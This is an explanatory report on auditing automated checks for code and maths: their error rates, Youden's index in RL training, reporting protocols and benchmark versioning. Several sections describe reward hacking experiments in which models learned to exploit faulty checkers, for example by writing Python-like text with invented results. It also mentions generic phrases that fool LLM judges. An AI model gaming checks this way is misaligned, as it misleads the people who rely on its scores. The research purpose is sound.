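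Zhang measured how often a judge would score a random correct program above a random wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 89% on programs from a small model but 62% on its own. MiMo-v2.5-Pro reached 79% and 64%. When each judge scored the other's programs, every result was between 59% and 64%, so the programs themselves seem to cause the difficulty, rather than a model judging its own work. But the experiment covered only two judges and one benchmark, and the judges may largely have been detecting which tasks had weak tests.

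### What Youden's index predicts about training

In reinforcement learning, the check's verdicts change the model, and the model's outputs then change the rate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed when training on an imperfect check still helps. Their answer depends on Youden's index,

J = 1 − a − r

Youden's J is the share of correct outputs that a check accepts minus the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. It is 1 for a perfect check, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate. It is also the denominator in the Rogan-Gladen correction.

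The analysis covers GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task. If accepted attempts earn 1 and rejected ones earn 0, correct attempts earn 1 − r on average and wrong ones earn a. The difference is J. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, σ, so correct attempts end up with an average advantage of J/σ over wrong ones. If b is the share of attempts that are wrong and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest version of the model

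rate of change of b = −η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²

As long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, the other factors on the right are positive, so the sign of J determines how the share of wrong attempts changes. The share falls towards zero if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and rises towards 100% if J is negative. A check with a = 60% and r = 30% has a J of only 0.1, but the equation still predicts that training on it will eventually work. A task the model never solves stays unsolved even with a perfect check, because there is no correct attempt to reward.

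Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B on Python tasks and randomly corrupting the rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But training runs are finite, so noise can still lower the final result. Gupta and Joshi report that the model reached 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it reached 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

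Results from other models are less consistent. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was 0.4. A positive J therefore does not guarantee that training will work, even when the errors are random.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

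A model can't exploit random errors, because no kind of wrong output passes more often than another. Real checks, however, tend to accept the same wrong output every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of error on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the right answer is always known.

The experiments started with a correct checker and added one kind of error at a time. The table shows how often two models were right on 500 new problems after 500 training steps. Before training, under the same sampling settings, Qwen3-1.7B was right 20.6% of the time and OLMo3-7B 16.2%.

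| Errors added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The checker in the last row never rejected a correct answer, so r was zero and J could not fall below zero. Based on the sign of J, training should have helped or, at worst, done nothing, but both models lost almost all their ability to solve the problems.

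The prediction fails because it assumes all wrong outputs are equally likely to pass. At the start, an ordinary response from Qwen earned a reward about a fifth of the time, while a response containing "python" always did. The models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", they mostly added it to ordinary reasoning, so they still got many answers right.

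Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how common the rewarded behaviour was before training and whether responses with that behaviour were more or less accurate than average. They trained OLMo3-7B with many three-word triggers. Responses containing two of these, "reason step by" and "let me verify", were slightly less accurate than average. The first trigger appeared in 12.8% of responses, and rewarding it reduced accuracy to about 2% because the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. The second appeared in only 5.9%, and accuracy still reached about 89% when it was rewarded.

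A checker with a lower error rate at the start of training can still lead to a worse result. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the true value instead of both, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Training still ended worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the checker rewarded consistent overestimates or underestimates.

The starting model matters too. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty rule accepted none of its wrong answers, and the model learned about as well as with a correct checker. An audit of that model's outputs would have missed the fault that ruined training for the other two models.

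Using a correct checker every tenth step largely prevented the weaker results with "Certainly" and with near misses, but preventing the collapse with "python" required using it every second step. The main patterns also appeared in a model with 32 billion parameters. However, all of these errors were planted, and the experiments used only one kind of arithmetic problem.

### Training on a real test suite

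Zhang tested how the errors already in a real test suite affect training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data. Zhang then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, using five random seeds. In one set of runs, rewards were based on the original tests. In the other, they were based only on the larger set of tests that Zhang used to find false acceptances. The training was otherwise the same.

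Zhang then tested both sets of models on 292 other tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, and scored all of them with the larger tests.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra training reward from the original tests | 8.37 points |
| Advantage on new tasks from training on the larger tests | 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74) |
| Share of rewarded false acceptances that were truly wrong | 47.57% |
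| Correlation between the audit before training and false acceptances during it | 0.80 |

The weak tests made training look more successful than it was, but they did little measurable harm to the model's ability. Zhang had decided in advance to count a loss of less than 1.5 points as small, and the upper limit on the loss was 0.75. Both sets of models also improved on new tasks, so the small difference doesn't mean that training had failed in both.

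Only part of the 8.37 points is reward for wrong code. In the runs with the original tests, 8.82% of attempts were false acceptances according to the larger tests. Of these, 47.57% were truly wrong, so about 4% of all attempts earned a reward for a real error. The 47.57% figure is exploratory and depends on the rules for excluding faults in the larger tests. It fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as Zhang found more of those faults.

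In the audit before training, the untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the larger ones. Tasks with a high share before training also tended to have a high share during it, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 216 tasks, or 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. On the 77 training tasks that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

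A clean result for a single task was less reliable, because the untrained model sometimes passed the original tests only once or twice in 16 attempts. Programs written later, during training, revealed weak tests on 74 tasks where the audit had found none. The audit was still useful for deciding what to repair first. Zhang estimates that fixing the tests for the worst 18 tasks would remove about half of the false acceptances, although some of the repairs would be to the larger tests.

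The model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. False acceptances made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could explain. Untrained models made most of the same characteristic mistakes. On the task with the most persistent false acceptances, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so the model was not repeating one program that passed the tests.

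In the "python" experiment, a single easily learned habit guaranteed a reward. On MBPP, by contrast, a wrong program had to pass the tests for its particular task, and a correct program earned the same reward. Some groups of attempts still favoured errors. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed those tests failed the larger ones.

Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. The truly wrong share was 45.37% and 62.78%, respectively, and the audit's correlations were 0.81 and 0.70. Runs of 800 steps with these models also showed no growth in exploitation. The experiment was sensitive enough to make that result informative for DeepSeek-Coder, but for Llama it would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

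The effect on new tasks with weak tests is less clear. Training on the original tests produced results that were 1.60 points worse with the first model but 1.39 points better with DeepSeek-Coder.

All three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short Python exercises. A larger model might find weaknesses that these models didn't, and a longer run would give training more chances to reinforce exploiting them. The 800-step runs reused the same 250 tasks, so they don't show what would happen on different ones. Long software projects may also offer more ways to pass the checks without doing the work.

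Models have learned to exploit errors that nobody planted in other kinds of check. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a language-model judge tended to accept generic opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi found no similar training studies of agents working on long tasks.

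## What to report beside a pass rate

A false-acceptance rate changes with the solver, the tasks and the number of attempts, so a published rate means little without the conditions under which someone measured it. The statement "72% passed" gives none of them. A reader who wants to know how many of the outputs are right needs eight more facts:

1. which rate the audit measured, such as the share of wrong outputs accepted (a) or the wrong share of accepted outputs (w)
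2. the two counts behind that rate
3. which solver produced the outputs, and in how many attempts
4. who decided that an output was wrong, by what standard, and how many cases they left undecided
5. a 95% interval
6. the false-rejection rate, r
7. the version and settings of the check
8. the date of the audit

Counts let readers recalculate a rate when two versions of it differ. Wu and colleagues quote the SWE-ABS result as 2,184 of 11,041 patches because that paper's abstract and main table give different rounded rates. Counts also show when a rate is undefined. Ray prints "N/A" rather than zero for the false-rejection rate of a test set with no correct outputs.

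The counts must use the same unit as the pass rate. In their study of the ordering agent, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the automatic gate catches about a fifth of defects. If so, when the gate flags 10% of an agent's turns, about 50% could be defective. They call this only an order-of-magnitude illustration, because their estimate is a share of defect patterns and the correction needs a share of turns.

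The settings matter because the same checker can give different verdicts under different settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently, so their false-rejection rates on those answers ranged from about 5% to 46%.

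The choice of judge can matter even more. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used five language models to check the grading criteria of medical benchmarks for faults. One model marked 1.6% of the criteria as easy to exploit, and another marked 41.9%. The same models agreed closely when they used the criteria to grade answers, so their agreement on grades was not evidence that they would agree on which criteria were faulty.

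A report should include the false-rejection rate because a check can lower its false-acceptance rate by rejecting more outputs. Wu and colleagues describe PATCH-SIM, a filter for software patches that rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and kept all 29 correct ones in one test. A later study applied it to ten repair tools and counted how often a tool's first-choice patch for a bug was correct. With the filter, that count fell from 176 to 127.

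### Two protocols from autumn 2026

Gupta and Joshi wrote their reporting protocol for people who train models on a check's verdicts, while Wu and colleagues wrote theirs for people who evaluate software patches. The table compares the protocols' main items.

| | Gupta and Joshi | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The check | identity, version and settings | tests run, software versions and the result of each test |
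| Its errors | both error rates, or Youden's index, with an interval | counts of wrong patches caught and correct patches kept |
| When to measure | at the start and end of training | after the solver has chosen its patch |
| Deliberate attacks | probes of checks that use a language model | not listed |
| Cases without a verdict | rate of invalid responses | skipped tests, errors and timeouts |
| Disputed cases | not listed | reasons, disagreements and uncertain labels |
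| Cost of checking | not listed | listed |

Both protocols separate the two kinds of error and require enough detail to reproduce a verdict. Gupta and Joshi want the error rates measured twice on the model's own outputs, because training changes those outputs. They also want the check tested with attacks, because ordinary outputs may never expose a weakness. In work they cite, single symbols and generic opening phrases raised the average false-acceptance rate to 80.6% for a judge built on Llama 3 70B and 14.6% for one built on GPT-4o.

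Publishing only Youden's index, J = 1 − a − r, would leave out the separate values of a, the share of wrong outputs accepted, and r, the share of correct outputs rejected. Readers need both to interpret a pass rate. In the 500-output example, a is 30%, r is 4.4% and J is 0.66. A check with the two rates swapped has the same J, but on the same outputs it passes 46%, of which about 3% are wrong, while the first check passes 72%, of which 15% are wrong.

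Wu and colleagues put more weight on how the evidence was produced. They ask which tests the solver could see while it worked, and they count a hidden test as seen if the solver learned its result. In one experiment they describe, 21.8% of the patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed a set of generated tests failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the model revised its patches against the generated tests, the share rose to 25.5%. For GPT-4o, it rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

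Wu and colleagues also keep uncertain cases as a separate category, such as the 51 of 77 suspicious SWE-bench patches that reviewers couldn't settle. Gupta and Joshi's table has no such category, so two laboratories could both follow it and count those 51 patches in opposite ways. Wu and colleagues ask for variation between runs but not for a confidence interval, which would also account for chance in which outputs the reviewers read. Neither group asks for the date of the audit in its table. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol still needs to be tested to see whether it improves decisions about software.

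### A model report

A report on the 500-output example could fit in one table. The counts and rates come from the audit worked through earlier. The solver, reviewers, versions and dates are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pass rate | 360 of 500 (72%, interval 68–76%) |
| Solver | Model M 2.1, one attempt at each of 500 tasks |
| Check | Test suite 1.2, default settings, ran on all 500 outputs |
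| Standard | The program does what the request asks; style and speed ignored |
| Reviewers | Two engineers working separately, who did not see the check's verdicts; a third settled disagreements |
| Accepted outputs reviewed | Random 200 of 360: 30 wrong, none undecided |
| Rejected outputs reviewed | Random 70 of 140: 7 correct, none undecided |
| Wrong share of accepted outputs (w) | 15% (11–21%) |
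| False-acceptance rate (a) | 30% (22–38%) |
| False-rejection rate (r) | 4.4% (1.3–7.4%) |
| Estimated true success rate (t) | 64% (59–69%) |
| Audit date | 2–6 November 2026 |
| Not covered | Reviewers' own mistakes, deliberate attacks, retries, other solvers |

If there is room for only one sentence, it could read: "Model M passed 72% of tasks, but its estimated true success rate is 64% (59–69%), based on an audit of 270 outputs."

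Undecided cases would turn some entries into ranges. If the reviewers had left another 10 of the 200 accepted outputs undecided, w would be between 15% and 20%, and the estimated success rate between 60% and 64%, not counting sampling error.

The same audit also supports several statements that are true and misleading:

| Statement | Calculation |
|---|---|
| "The check passes 96% of correct outputs" | 306 of 320 |
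| "The check gives the right verdict 86% of the time" | 432 of 500 |
| "The check wrongly accepts only 11%" | 54 of 500 |

None of them shows that 30% of the wrong outputs pass. The first covers only correct outputs, and the second depends heavily on the mix of correct and wrong outputs. For example, Wu and colleagues describe a set of 1,988 patches of which only 83 were labelled correct, so a check that rejected all 1,988 would be right 96% of the time.

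The third is the most harmful because it sounds like the false-acceptance rate. A reader who used 10.8% as a in the correction formula, and the matching figure for false rejections (14 of 500, or 2.8%) as r, would get a success rate of 71% instead of 64%. The 8.5% that VentureBeat reported for SWE-Bench Pro could be misused in the same way, because it is probably a share of all attempts.

### Should the headline score be corrected?

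The case for publishing a corrected score is that people read a pass rate as a success rate. In the example, they would believe the success rate is 72% when the audit suggests 64%. The usual margin of error doesn't account for the check's mistakes, so the interval around the pass rate, 68% to 76%, doesn't include 64%.

The main objection concerns leaderboards, where a maintainer who has audited one system may want to apply its error rates to all the others. A shared correction multiplies every gap between systems by the same factor and, as long as 1 − a − r is positive, keeps the systems in the same order, so it can't fix a wrong ranking. In Fiedler's comparison of two small models, it widened a false lead from 13 points to 33. Leaderboards may have the same problem. When Yu and colleagues re-judged one with stronger tests, the order changed, which suggests that the original tests had accepted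 wrong outputs from some agents more often than from others.

One option is to audit every system separately, which removes the need to assume equal error rates. But at 270 reviews each, a leaderboard of 30 systems needs 8,100 reviews. Each estimate would still have a margin of error of about 5 points, and the difference between two systems a margin of about 7, so the audits couldn't distinguish systems with similar scores.

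Another option is to publish a range of possible success rates. If the check is known only to accept between 20% and 40% of wrong outputs and reject between 0% and 10% of correct ones, a pass rate of 72% is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 53% to 74%. For a pass rate of 70%, the range is 50% to 71%. These ranges reflect the uncertainty accurately, but they overlap so much that readers can learn almost nothing from them about which system is better.

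A range works better than a single figure when an audit has covered only some of the outputs. If every rejected output is wrong, as METR assumed in its main analysis, 306 of the example's outputs (61%) are correct. If every rejected output is correct, the figure rises to 89%. Auditing only the accepted outputs therefore gives a useful lower limit of 61%.

Ranges also help when a check is so weak that 1 − a − r might be zero or negative. Some of the resamples used to calculate an interval will then give meaningless estimates. Discarding those resamples could make the result look more precise than it is. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a study of safety models for drug discovery, recommends reporting the uncertainty or a justified range instead.

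The remaining option is to keep the raw score and print the audit result beside it. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports raw and corrected scores for 103 image-recognition models on part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that earlier models had got wrong. The faults were mostly in the answer key, and correcting them raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. The raw and corrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.90, so about one pair of models in 20 switched order.

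That study also shows why the raw score should stay visible. The language-model judges that corrected the labels missed about a third of the errors that a human annotator found. The team also measured how much better 22 of the models did than their accuracy on ordinary images predicted. The judges' corrections to the whole benchmark moved this figure from −3.7 points to +2.1, while human corrections to about half of the benchmark moved it from −12.5 to −8.4. Someone who saw only the +2.1 would have concluded that the models did better than predicted, which the human corrections don't support.

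The best default is to report the raw pass rate with an audit beside it, because this keeps the score comparable with earlier ones and lets readers apply their own standard. But people quote the headline number and drop the rest, so the estimated success rate should appear on the same line as the pass rate, and only for systems that have been audited. Auditing each system separately is worthwhile when a decision depends on which of a few systems is better.

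### What evaluators publish now

Complete error reports are still rare. Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that researchers seldom describe a check in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors. Even researchers who propose a better check may omit its false-acceptance rate, as happened with TinyV, a small model that reconsiders answers a rule-based checker has rejected.

Kim and colleagues' paper comes closest to a full report among the benchmark papers of 2026. They print raw and corrected values side by side, along with their judge's detection rate (87.1%) and the share of non-matches it correctly recognised (96.8%). They note that their main conclusions hold with either set of values.

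Other papers give only part of the information. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that certifies answers to difficult exam questions. The system ran to completion on 185 of 200 questions and certified 105 answers, of which 96 were right. A reader can calculate from these counts that w is 8.6% (interval about 5% to 16%), but not how many wrong answers the system refused to certify.

*FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, reports that 9 of 168 attempts failed although the work was correct. Task contributors found these by writing reports on why attempts had failed. A search of failures can't find wrong work that passed, so correcting the errors it finds can only raise scores.

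For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers reviewed 58 verdicts by an automatic grader and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts were rejections, which is encouraging, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many of the 58 verdicts were passes. If half were, up to about 10% of passes could still be wrong by the rule of three. The engineers also saw the grader's reasoning before judging its verdicts, which may have made them less likely to disagree.

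Many papers give only an agreement rate. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), one human grader agreed with the automatic grader on 91 of 98 answers (93%) about long conversations. That rate alone doesn't show whether the seven disagreements were false acceptances, false rejections or a mixture. But the paper also reports that five of them came from a single question on which the automatic grader had accepted the answers.

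Leaderboards usually show less. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard gives a margin of about 2 points for each score but no error rate for its tests, and its top two entries are 0.3 points apart. Scale's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard uses binomial margins based on 730 problems, which come to about 3.6 points for a score of 43.7%. That margin does not account for errors in the tests, though OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks broken.

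Some evaluators publish a second score when they know that one counting rule could mislead. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) explains that another model was used for some tasks that Fable refused. Counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 22.90% to 10.69% on SRE Bench.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model's tests and risks. For some results in the card, OpenAI counted refusals as successes to get an upper limit on what the model could do, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a commentary that quotes the card. This is a cautious choice when assessing danger, but the commentary suggests that it may have produced a few of the largest apparent gains over earlier models.

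Official guidance covers much of the method. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published voluntary draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which includes a section on analysing and reporting results. In July 2026, NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which advises evaluators to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample, report uncertainty and keep the judge's logs. The NAAIMES guidance doesn't recommend publishing the check's two error rates, so an evaluator could follow it and still give readers only a pass rate and a margin of error.

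### New labels for repaired tests

Repairing a benchmark changes its scores even if no model has changed. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks. Some depended on outside software that had since changed, some allowed too little time or memory, and some had instructions that didn't match the tests. One task's instructions specified a database query in one dialect, but its tests checked for another.

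Buchanan, Linderman and Re's *Benchmarks as Software* compared 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. Scores rose by as much as 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). Someone who compared an old score with a new one could have mistaken the repair for a large improvement in a model. The maintainers avoided this by releasing the repaired tasks as version 2.1, and Terminal-Bench's *Benchmarks* page lists versions 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 separately. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* also uses a separate dataset name for version 1.1.

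NAAIMES recommends three-part version numbers, in which the first part changes with the design, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. Which part changes doesn't indicate how much scores will change. Terminal-Bench's 12-point change came with a new second part, and a bug fix to a log reader changed the recorded outcome for 79 SWE-bench patches. A dated log should therefore include each change's effect on scores, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page does. For example, according to its entry for version 2.0.3, the changes should not affect existing scores.

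Maintainers can separate the effect of new tests from changes in the solver by running both versions of the tests on the same stored outputs. Suppose the new tests reject 40 of the 54 false acceptances among the 500 outputs, along with 4 correct outputs that the old tests accepted. The pass rate drops from 72% to 63%, although 64% of the outputs are correct in both cases. The false-acceptance rate falls from 30% to about 8%, and the false-rejection rate rises from 4.4% to 5.6%, so the error rates from the old audit no longer apply. Both scores should stay on record, as "72% on version 1.2" and "63% on version 1.3".

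If the repair also changed the instructions, as it did for the database task, the solver has to attempt the task again instead of relying on stored outputs. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping old releases available and rerunning a fixed group of systems, so that readers can tell how much of a new score comes from the new tasks.
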